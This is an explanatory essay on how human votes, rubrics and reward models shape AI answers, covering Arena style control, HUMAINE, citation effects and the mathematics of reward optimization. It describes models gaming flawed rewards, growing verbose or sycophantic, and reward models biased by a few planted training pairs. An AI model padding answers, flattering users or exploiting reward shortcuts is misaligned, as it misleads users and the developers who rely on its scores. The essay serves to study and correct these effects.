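Rubrics go further than separate scores by replacing broad criteria such as accuracy with specific statements, each worth a certain number of points, that a grader marks as true or false of a given answer. A prominent example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations about health and more than 48,000 rubric items, which 262 physicians helped to write. Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for harmful or unwanted content. A language model checks each reply against the items for its conversation.

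The score for a reply is

score = points from all items the reply meets / total of all positive points available

Suppose a user who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. A rubric in the style of HealthBench might award 10 points for warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, 6 for suggesting a safer painkiller or a call to a pharmacist, and 4 for asking about other symptoms. It might deduct 9 for telling the user to stop taking the blood thinner. The positive points total 20. A reply that meets the first two items scores 16/20, or 0.80. One that meets all three but tells the user to stop the blood thinner scores (20 − 9)/20, or 0.55.

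The physician who writes the items decides how much a missing warning matters compared with a missing question, and the same weights then apply to every reply. This is close to Dawes's recommendation that people choose what to look for and a formula combine what they find. It also protects against a grader favoring a reply because it has nine citations, provided that no item awards points for citations.

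Developers can train a model on the same score instead of a reward model's output. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a rubric for each question and another grade the answers from the model being trained. They compared adding up the points for each rubric item with showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. Both methods worked better than asking for an overall mark without a rubric, and the overall mark with a rubric did somewhat better than the sum. The overall mark may have reflected things that the separate items missed, or corrected for items that overlapped.

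A quality that no item mentions has zero weight in the sum. Two replies about ibuprofen can both score 0.80 even if one is patient with a frightened user and the other is curt. Training won't necessarily make the model curt, because patience may accompany other behaviour that earns points. But if a reply has room for either a patient sentence or another fact, but not both, including the fact earns more reward.

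Which of the two heat-pump answers scores higher depends on what the rubric lists. A rubric might give 5 points for estimating running costs, 2 for covering maintenance and 3 for citing sources. The long answer might earn all 10 points, and the short one only the 3 for its sources. If the rubric also gave 8 points for saying that the result depends on the house's heat loss, the long answer would score 10/18, or 0.56, and the short one 11/18, or 0.61. The short answer would now score higher because the added item rewards its candour, which the original rubric didn't count.

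Candour can therefore enter a rubric, at least in part, and HealthBench has many items about asking for missing context and dealing with uncertainty. But it classifies 39% of its items as concerning completeness, the largest group, and only about 8% as concerning the quality of communication. This emphasis may be reasonable in medicine, where leaving out a warning can be dangerous. However, it gives a reply many more chances to earn points by adding facts than by expressing them well, and a longer reply has room for more facts.

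Qualities that depend on the whole answer are harder to write as checklist items. An author can ask whether a reply "acknowledges the user's grief", but a model can satisfy that item with a stock phrase that makes the reply worse. The author can add a penalty for stock phrases, but it will cover only the ones they have thought of. To find the others, somebody has to read high-scoring replies without the checklist and compare their impression with the score.

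## Length, lists and citations in human votes

Most people who vote on AI answers have no checklist, and most analyses of their votes find that longer answers win more often. Longer answers may also be better, so this doesn't show that length wins votes at the expense of qualities that are harder to judge, such as accuracy or candour. To test that, an analyst has to separate the effects of length and quality statistically, find votes in which the longer answer was worse in some way, or run an experiment that changes only the length.

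### How style control works

Arena's style control is an attempt at statistical separation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, extend the Bradley–Terry model. Each AI model still has a strength, β, but the formula gains a term for each style feature:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one countable feature, such as length in tokens (words or word fragments), and each γ is the coefficient that weights that difference. The software estimates the strengths and the coefficients together, choosing the values that best predict the votes.

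Twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable in an answer of 500 tokens, but they double an answer of 20. Li and colleagues therefore divide the difference by the total:

relative difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The difference in length between two answers, divided by their combined length, is 20/1,020, or 0.02, for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. For the two heat-pump answers, at 450 and 140 words, it is 310/590, or 0.53. The features also need a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. The usual unit is one standard deviation, so a coefficient gives the change in the log odds of winning when an answer's lead on that feature grows by that amount.

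Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, a log odds of 0.405, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer. If the length coefficient is 0.238, length accounts for 0.238 of the 0.405. The remaining 0.167 is the difference in strength, so the first model should win about 54% of votes when the answers are equally long.

The regression can separate the effect of length from a model's strength only because the gap in length between two models varies from question to question. If a model wins more often when its answer is relatively long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But the answer may have been long because it contained more substance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then count some of the improvement as style, and the adjusted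 ranking would penalize a model for being thorough.

### What moves votes on Arena and SEAL Showdown

In April 2025, Arena published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, in which Chen, Chiang and colleagues report coefficients of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. Between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes, while a one-standard-deviation lead in headers, lists or bold text would win less than 51%. The length advantage equals about 41 points on a chess-style rating scale, eight times the gap between the top two models on Arena's leaderboard in November 2026.

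Chen and colleagues also had a language model label each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one. Tone is hard to count, but it seems to influence votes about as much as headers do. Its influence may be greater than these figures suggest, because a five-way label measures tone much less precisely than software counts tokens. Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, though models that write warmly may also be better in other ways.

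Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted a more flexible model to Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 that let tastes vary between people and between questions. Longer answers had an advantage on every topic, with an average coefficient of 0.694. This isn't comparable with Arena's 0.238, because Caoui's unit is a standard deviation of length itself, roughly 1,200 tokens, rather than a relative difference. The estimate is also sensitive to the model's assumptions, falling to 0.086 when Caoui assumed that everyone had the same tastes.

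In the flexible version, the length coefficient has a standard deviation of 1.098 across voters. If tastes follow the bell curve that Caoui assumes, then on a typical question about a quarter of voters prefer the shorter answer. Voters also favoured more capable models after the adjustment for style. A model that scored 10 points higher on a 100-point index of benchmark results gained 0.341 in log odds.

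The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard run by Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. The company occasionally interrupts people's ordinary conversations in its own chat application to ask them to compare two answers. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

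Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because slower answers won more often. It suggests that users may see a long wait as a sign of deeper thought. Another possible explanation is that models spend the most time on questions where extra reasoning helps most. Caoui found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, won less often than their benchmark scores would predict, and attributed this to slow responses. That explanation is doubtful, because Caoui's data did not include loading times and Scale AI found that slower answers won more often.

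Few people want an answer to load slowly for its own sake, so if slower answers do get more votes, it is probably because people take the wait as a sign of quality. Length could work in the same way. Some influences on votes have even less to do with quality. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began correcting for two biases in comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both as it does for length, by adding a term to the regression.

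### Citations that don't support the claim

People who vote for a long answer may be voting for its content. This is easier to test with citations, because an analyst can check whether the cited page supports the claim. Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from people comparing AI systems that search the web. Voters favored longer answers (coefficient 0.334) and answers with more citations (0.209). On simple factual questions, the length coefficient fell to 0.156, so voters seem to care less about length when a short answer is enough.

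To see whether voters distinguish good citations from bad ones, the researchers took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. A language model split each answer into claims and labelled the page cited for each claim as supporting it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

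This is the clearest sign in the voting data that voters can favor a countable feature at the expense of a quality harder to judge. Anyone can see that a sentence has a citation, but they have to open and read the cited page to find out whether it supports the sentence. If an irrelevant citation attracts as many votes as a supporting one, a developer who wants votes has little incentive to check that citations support the text.

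However, the two coefficients may be less alike than they look. By a rough calculation, 800 votes would give each a standard error of at least 0.07, so supporting citations could matter considerably more to voters than irrelevant ones. The "irrelevant" label also covers failures ranging from invented connections to claims that go slightly beyond the source, and voters may still have found some of these citations useful. Answers with many citations usually make many claims, and voters may have been rewarding the claims. The analysis is correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues stress, and can't separate these possibilities.

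Voters also seem to notice which sources an answer cites. With the number of citations held constant, answers that linked to technical sites, community blogs and social media tended to get more votes, and those that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer. In losing answers that cited Wikipedia, the researchers found that the articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a request about current events. Reasoning models generally won more often than similar models without reasoning, even though they cited fewer sources.

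The researchers also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in Arena's general chat section, with and without web search, and turned off its citations to avoid biasing the votes. The two versions were about even, with 143 wins for the one with search and 156 for the one without. The version with search still did better on factual questions, where searching presumably improved the content. Nobody voted on the same answers with the citations visible, so the experiment didn't measure how many votes the citations would have added.

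In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default because it had noticed that style had different effects there and wanted to study them. The default ranking therefore included any advantage models gained from length.

### A dataset in which verbosity doesn't win

The main evidence against a general preference for length comes from HUMAINE, a project run by Prolific, the platform that supplied participants for the paid hiring task. Paid participants in the UK and the US choose a topic and send the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). They then choose the better model overall and on each of four dimensions: task performance; communication style; fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety.

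Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner, up to June 2026. It reports odds ratios, which show how much a lead of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning. After adjustment for each model's overall strength, the ratio was 1.28 for substance, meaning how well the answer achieved the user's goal. It was 1.12 for sycophancy and 0.96 for verbosity, so more verbose answers did slightly worse.

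To make these results comparable with the regression coefficients, the table shows the share of votes that an answer would win against one from an equally strong model if it led by one standard deviation on the feature. The units still differ between datasets, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Data | Feature | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Length | 55.9% |
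| | Headers | 50.7% |
| | Lists | 50.5% |
| | Bold text | 50.3% |
| Miroyan and colleagues | Length | 58.3% |
| | Number of citations | 55.2% |
| | Supporting citations | 57.1% |
| | Irrelevant citations | 56.8% |
| Prolific | Substance | 56.1% |
| | Sycophancy | 52.8% |
| | Verbosity | 49.0% |

The conflict over length most likely arises because Prolific measured something other than word count. Prolific reports that only about 15% of winning answers were the wordier of the two. If "wordier" meant having more words, almost every pair would have a wordier answer, so 15% would mean that longer answers nearly always lost. An odds ratio of 0.96 rules that out. It seems more likely that a language model scored verbosity on a coarse scale and that most pairs tied.

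A judge who scores verbosity is probably looking for padding rather than length. That would explain why Prolific found almost no correlation between verbosity and substance (−0.02), even though an answer that covers more usually needs more words. It would also fit the comments from participants, who praised some models for depth and complained about "walls of text". Voters could therefore like long answers and still dislike padding.

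The setting may also affect how people judge long answers. Conversations in Caoui's Arena data averaged 1.3 turns, while the median HUMAINE conversation in Petrova and colleagues' data had six. Long answers become tiring over six turns, especially for people who are paid to finish a task. Arena visitors come by choice and may enjoy examining a detailed answer.

Preferences could also have changed as answers grew. The average answer in Caoui's data rose from 563 tokens in mid-2024 to 995 in mid-2025, and the next few hundred tokens may help a reader less than the previous few hundred did. A difference in statistical controls is a weaker explanation, because both Arena and Prolific adjust for model strength, and Prolific's ratio for verbosity was below 1 even without the adjustment. Counting the tokens in HUMAINE's answers and running Arena's regression on them would be the obvious check. Outsiders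 can't easily do this because Prolific doesn't release the conversations, partly to stop developers from tuning models to them.

Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that their judgement is sound. Its headline result is that wins on substance outnumber "cheap wins" by about 2.5 to 1. A cheap win goes to an answer that was less effective but more verbose or flattering. The gap between the two kinds of win was only 6 to 10 percentage points, which implies that together they make up less than a quarter of contests, and we can infer little about the rest from the ratio.

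Prolific also published less convenient findings, including that voters rewarded sycophancy. The odds ratio for sycophancy fell from 1.33 to 1.12 when adjusted for model strength. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but weak models lose more often, so they would lower the unadjusted ratio. The drop suggests instead that the more sycophantic models also tended to win for other reasons.

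### Trust and candour

HUMAINE is more informative about unquantified qualities, because participants judged some of them directly. Petrova and colleagues report that participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. Across age groups, ties were less common on communication style (17% to 20%) and task performance (32% to 39%) than on trust, ethics and safety.

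People may still care about trust despite these ties. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that everyday conversations about sport or cooking rarely test trustworthiness. Trustworthiness may also be hard to judge from the answers alone, as evaluability would predict. In all three cases, people vote based on other qualities, and we can't tell from the record which case applies. A model could therefore become less reliable without losing many votes, as long as users didn't catch its mistakes.

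Asking about trust separately may not help much, because people's ratings of different qualities tend to be correlated. Prolific found that a single factor explained 65% of the variance in the five ratings. It interprets this as a halo effect, in which a person's overall impression of a model affects how they rate each quality. But the same pattern would appear if some models were better at everything. If there is a halo effect, a trust rating mostly reflects which model the person liked.

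In about 17% of votes, people preferred one model overall but rated the other higher on at least one dimension. When that dimension was trust, the conversation was often about health, law, relationships or religion. Something else must have outweighed trust in these votes, though not necessarily length. Prolific could predict only about 66% of choices from length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and quality scores, compared with 50% by guessing. Many votes evidently depend on things that neither a count nor a language model's score captures.

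Answers that are candid about uncertainty seem to win fewer votes. In the HUMAINE data, the answer whose confidence better matched its evidence was slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91. Caoui found that, compared with a neutral tone, a tentative tone had a coefficient of −0.215 and an assertive tone −0.044, so voters weren't just rewarding confidence. The short heat-pump answer might avoid much of this penalty because it specifies which facts are missing and what to do about them. Putting "might" or "could" in every sentence would make an answer more tentative but no more candid.

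Older research had similar results. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that people clearly disliked it when models admitted their limits, preferred answers that supported their own views, and were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models were.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), varied how assertive the outputs were and found that people perceived fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. They also found that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors. Petrova and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to rely on preference scores alone. The experiment used much weaker models than today's, but it identifies a problem that a regression on votes can miss. A confident tone may change how accurate an answer seems rather than compete with accuracy for weight, so a voter who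 cares only about accuracy could still pick the wrong answer.

### Length or the information it carries

Controlled experiments provide better evidence that length itself affects people. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), varied the explanations that accompanied a language model's answers. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People seem to treat length as evidence of correctness, much as they do assertiveness. The participants judged single answers rather than voting between two, so the experiment doesn't show how much this confidence affects votes. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers did compare answers, and they rated long ones with major errors above short, correct ones.

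A preference for length can still be sensible if longer answers usually contain more of what people want. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, propose that an answer's quality depends on its desirability and its information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. The researchers measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question.

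They tested the idea with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. When one of GPT-4's answers was repeated three times, it lost to a single copy more often than not. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated details also lost to ordinary answers of about the same length. But when GPT-4 wrote detailed, ordinary and concise answers to the same questions, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least often. Whether GPT-4 preferred a longer answer evidently depended on its content.

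The theory is harder to test than these results suggest. If a longer answer loses, defenders of the theory can say that the extra text made the answer less desirable, so almost any result fits. Information mass also doesn't depend on truth. An invented statistic can be as hard to predict from the question as a real one, and so adds to information mass in the same way. A judge who rewards information mass and can't detect the invention would prefer the false answer.

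The bigger limitation is that the judge was a language model. Hu and colleagues also found that the chosen answers in 14 preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones, but they did not repeat the copying and padding tests with people. People would surely notice an answer repeated three times, but they might miss padding on an unfamiliar subject, since recognizing it requires knowing what matters. HUMAINE suggests that ordinary users penalize padding a little, if its verbosity score measures padding.

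These findings suggest that people mostly reward length because they associate it with completeness and care. That is a reasonable rule when writing more takes effort and usually adds content. It is less reliable when a model can produce another 500 words in seconds, and least reliable when the reader can't check them. Caoui likewise warns that the length coefficient in the Arena estimates probably reflects a taste for completeness as well as for verbosity.

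### No numeral on the screen

None of these results shows quantification fixation, the tendency to give extra weight to numbers, because Arena's voters see no word count and nobody has tested whether showing one changes their votes. A positive coefficient for length shows only that longer answers tend to win.

Numbered citations come closer, but the Search Arena analysis compares answers with more and fewer citations, not the same citations with and without numbers. Readers might value nine links just as much if they were unnumbered icons.

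Comparison fluency could still be a common cause, but if ease of comparison were enough, headers, lists and bold text should have mattered more in Arena votes. They are as visible at a glance as length, yet their coefficients were at most an eighth as large. The regression may attribute some of their effect to length, because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. People may also need a reason to think a feature matters before they use it, however easy it is to compare. Length suggests effort and citations suggest evidence, but bold text suggests little of either.

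A voting site could test for the effect of numerals directly. It could print the number of words and sources above both answers in a random half of comparisons, and leave the other half as they are. The analyst would then replace the length term γz in the regression with

(γ + δL)z

where L is 1 if the counts are visible and 0 if they are not. The coefficient γ would measure the pull of length when voters see only the text, and δ would measure how much the printed number adds. If δ were close to zero, voters would be responding to the length that they could already see. If it were clearly positive, the numeral itself would be winning votes, as quantification fixation and specification seeking both predict.

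## How reward models learn and enlarge a tilt in the ratings

If a printed score wins extra votes for an answer, those votes also affect training. A reward model learns from thousands of such votes, and a developer then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Either step can enlarge a small tilt in the ratings, and training the reward model can also produce a tilt that the raters never had.

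### From a share of votes to a weight

A reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula turns the share of people who choose an option into a gap between two scores. The gap equals the log odds, which is the natural logarithm of that share divided by the share who chose the other option. In Chang and colleagues' promotion experiment, 44.2% of participants chose the more ambitious engineer when only advancement had a number, and 21.8% did when only retention had one:

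ln(0.442/0.558) = −0.23

ln(0.218/0.782) = −1.28

A reward model fitted to the first group's choices would place the ambitious engineer 0.23 points below the other, and one fitted to the second group's would place the same engineer 1.28 points below. The difference between these gaps is 1.04 when calculated before rounding. This is an illustration and not a measurement on AI data, since nobody trained a reward model on these choices.

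The tilt would largely cancel out if half the raters saw each format. Overall, 33.0% would choose the ambitious engineer, giving a gap of −0.71, almost the same as the −0.72 implied by the version with no numbers. But developers usually give every rater the same screen. If accuracy always has a score and candour never does, no ratings from the other format offset the tilt, and collecting more data brings the reward model closer to the wrong weights.

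A reward model can't determine those weights from a single pair. The ambitious engineer was 15 percentage points ahead on advancement and 20 behind on retention, so the swing of 1.04 could mean an extra weight of 0.70 for every 10 points of advancement, 0.52 less for every 10 points of retention, or some of each. The model needs many pairs with different trade-offs to tell these possibilities apart.

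A reward model is also normally given the question and the answers but not the scores that the raters saw. If raters chose an answer because of its accuracy score of 71, the model can only learn to reward something in the text that tends to accompany high scores, perhaps citations or a confident tone. The raters' tilt towards a quantified criterion could therefore lead the model to favour a countable feature of the text.

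### What training does with a tilted weight

In a simple mathematical model of what happens next, every answer has a value x₁ on a quantified criterion and x₂ on an unquantified one. Across the starting model's answers, these values follow a bell curve with average m and covariance matrix S, which records how much each value varies and how the two vary together. The reward is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Developers usually don't maximize the reward alone. They subtract a penalty, b times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(w·x/b) and rescales the results to add up to one. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the new probability is

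−½(x − m)ᵀS⁻¹(x − m) + w·x/b

This expression peaks where S⁻¹(x − m) = w/b, so the new average is

m + Sw/b

The spread of the answers stays the same. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the same result to study repairs to reward models.

Now suppose both values have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so answers that do well on one criterion tend to do badly on the other. Both criteria have a true weight of 1, and b is 1. Training on the true weights raises both averages by 0.5. If the reward model has instead learned a weight of 1.5 for the quantified criterion and 0.5 for the unquantified one, training raises the quantified average by 1.25 and lowers the unquantified average by 0.25.

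The true value of the answers rises by 1.0 in both cases, but the tilted reward moves the model further, with a KL divergence (wᵀSw/2b²) of 0.875 compared with 0.5. Developers limit this distance partly because a reward model becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. If the developer raises b to 1.32, so that the tilted reward moves the model no further than the true one would, the gain falls to 0.76, about 24% less than the true reward would achieve.

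The size of the loss depends on the tilt and on the correlation:

| Learned weights | Correlation | Change in quantified criterion | Change in unquantified criterion | True gain lost at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −0.5 | +0.50 | +0.50 | None |
| 1.26 and 0.74 | −0.5 | +0.89 | +0.11 | 9% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 | +1.25 | −0.25 | 24% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 | +1.50 | +0.50 | 11% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.75 | +1.25 | 4% |
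| 1 and 0 | −0.5 | +1.00 | −0.50 | 50% |

The weights of 1.26 and 0.74 correspond to the promotion experiment, assuming each option leads by one unit on its better criterion. At a correlation of −0.5, both criteria still improve with these weights, because the unquantified criterion gets worse only if the reward model gives the quantified one more than twice as much weight. When the two criteria are positively correlated, even a strong tilt does little damage.

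This analysis assumes that the reward is linear, that the values follow a bell curve and that training finds the exact optimum. In practice, each assumption fails to some extent. The analysis also assumes that each additional unit of accuracy is worth as much as the last, which probably makes the tilt look less harmful than it is.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about employees in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, paying more for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The best contract may then have weak incentives, or none. A language model's answers also have limited room, and a negative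 correlation in S has much the same effect as competition for a worker's time. A larger b corresponds to weaker incentives.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studies rewards that leave something out completely. In its model, people care about many attributes of the world, the reward includes only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. Under certain conditions, optimizing such a reward without limit makes people's overall situation arbitrarily bad. The last row of the table shows a mild version, in which half the gain is lost. If the omitted criterion mattered three times as much as the other, the same training would change the true value by 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is worse than not training at all.

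The main result doesn't depend on bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for any bounded feature g and reward r,

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/b)) / E[exp(r/b)]

where the covariance and the expectation are taken over the starting model's answers. When optimization is weak, this is approximately Cov(g, r)/b, which for a linear reward is the same as the shift derived above. In words, training makes a feature more common if the starting model's high-reward answers already have more of it.

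Training can therefore make a mildly preferred feature nearly universal, even if the reward model has learned the preference correctly. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers contain a list, and a list adds 0.5 to the reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would prefer the version with the list 62% of the time if nothing else differed. Training multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.5/b), so lists would appear in 41% of answers if b is 1, 76% if b is 0.25, and 96% if b is 0.125. In the last case, nearly every user would get a list, including the roughly 38% who would rather not have one.

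Shapira and colleagues also point out two complications. If the starting model almost never or almost always shows a behaviour, training has little variation to act on. And under strong optimization, a few answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average, so a behaviour can spread even if the reward model scores it lower on average. In their experiments on sycophancy, the reward model often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a user's false belief, and this tilt predicted whether training would make the model more sycophantic.

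### Length in the labels and in the rewards

The best-known early evidence comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets and measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one. They also measured how closely the reward followed length within sets of eight answers to the same question. Finally, they tried balancing the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference.

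| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | Prompts to a language model | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Across the three datasets, the human raters showed the weakest preference for length, yet the reward model trained on their choices followed length most closely. With so few datasets, this could be a coincidence, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that a reward model simply reproduces the tilt in its labels. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length hardly changed after balancing removed the tilt.

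Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to how the models learn. On most pairs, the reward models never became confident about which answer people preferred. They became confident mostly on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn in data where the other patterns were weak. The WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time.

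The language models trained on these rewards wrote much longer answers. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the gain in reward came from improvement among answers of similar length. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The model trained with this formula beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the model trained with the reward model. On the other two datasets, training with the formula did slightly better.

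Language models judged those comparisons and may favour length themselves, though they weren't only counting words. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than the length formula did, but won only 48% of comparisons. The experiments used small models from 2023, so the 2% figure is weak evidence about current systems. Their lasting contribution is the method of measuring how much of a gain in reward remains when length is held constant.

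### People and reward models on the same pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), people and reward models judged the same answers. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping everything else as similar as possible. In one jargon-filled rewrite, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". A second rewrite produced a matching plain version, so both answers in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

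Four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. On vagueness and jargon, they disagreed in more than half the cases. Across the five features, the presence of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. In the pairs that tested length, the models scored the wordier answer higher 60.1% of the time.

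Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as "nearly three times more predictive" of the models' preferences than of people's. This understates the difference, because the correlations have opposite signs. On average, people slightly disfavoured an exaggerated feature while the reward models favoured it, so the models weren't simply magnifying a preference people had.

Arena's voters do favour longer answers, but those often contain more information, while these rewrites were meant to add little besides words. A voter can respond to the information, but a reward model that has learned to use length as a shortcut will score longer answers higher even when they add no information. The rewrites were imperfect, however, because one longer answer about exercise also specified at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful.

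Not all of the 39.4% should count as reward model error. People disagree too, as the experts and users did on Search Arena, and another panel of three would surely have overturned some of the majorities in this study.

In the same study, the models preferred structured answers in 89.5% of pairs, while people had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the training pairs where only one answer was structured. The gap between these figures can overstate how much the models exaggerated people's preference, because the researchers counted a model as preferring whichever answer scored higher, however small the difference. A reward model that had learned the 65.5% preference exactly would pick the structured answer every time if nothing else differed. Majority voting makes people's preferences look stronger in a similar way, and the models mostly agreed with the human majority on structure.

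The researchers also tested three commercial language models as judges. The models preferred the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges could therefore introduce a tilt that the human ratings didn't have.

### How little evidence it takes

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested how much data it takes to bias a reward model. They started with 71,600 pairs labelled by GPT-4 and removed every answer that contained the format they were studying. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for a list or bold text, always marking the formatted answer as preferred.

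A reward model trained on the filtered data alone chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs, equal to 0.14% of the dataset, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate at which the model chose the bold version from 57.5% to 88%.

Reward models are less fragile than these percentages make them seem. The researchers had removed formatted answers from the other 99.3% of the data, so the planted pairs supplied all the direct evidence about lists and didn't have to outweigh the rest. In a dataset with thousands of lists, some preferred and some rejected for various reasons, 100 extra pairs would matter far less. The experiment is a better guide to rare features. If only a few hundred comparisons bear on a criterion, and raters happened to see a number for it, those comparisons could determine how much weight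 the reward model gives it.

Language models trained on these rewards then picked up the bias, using more lists and bold text than before. The bias grew faster when the language model kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training. One round of this with 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as training on answers collected in advance for 60,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding a list is easier for a model than improving the content, so the model learns to do that first.

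Work from 2026 shows that reward models still learn surface features, and that the tests of these models contain similar shortcuts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how rewards correlated with each answer's resemblance to the writing of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but every reward model tested had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some models' styles. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models do little better than chance when the worse answer has the more attractive style.

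*UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models, for features that give away the correct answer. In the part that checks whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten most informative features were things like length and formatting rather than particular words, and they mostly indicated the wrong answer. In the safety part, an answer that refused apologetically was almost always the right one. A reward model could therefore score well partly by learning shortcuts, and a developer who looked only at the score would not find out.

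### Raters or training

Shapira and colleagues argue that optimization can amplify a bias in the reward but can't create one. They trace the reward model's bias back to the people who labelled the data. Their argument seems right about optimization, which is the last step. But a tilt can also arise earlier, between the raters and the finished reward, even if no rater had one.

Suppose raters care only about quality and give length no weight at all. Longer answers happen to be better on average, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and quality. The reward model can measure length exactly, but its reading of quality is half noise, with a reliability of 0.5. If quality and length both have a variance of 1, the linear formula that best predicts the raters' judgements is

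0.43 × (noisy reading of quality) + 0.29 × (length)

The model gives length two-thirds as much weight as its measure of quality, because length helps predict the part of quality that the measure misses. This would improve its score on a test set of ordinary answers. It causes trouble only when a developer trains a language model on the formula, because the language model can add length without adding quality. The same would apply to any easily detected feature that tends to accompany something harder to detect, as citations tend to accompany careful research.

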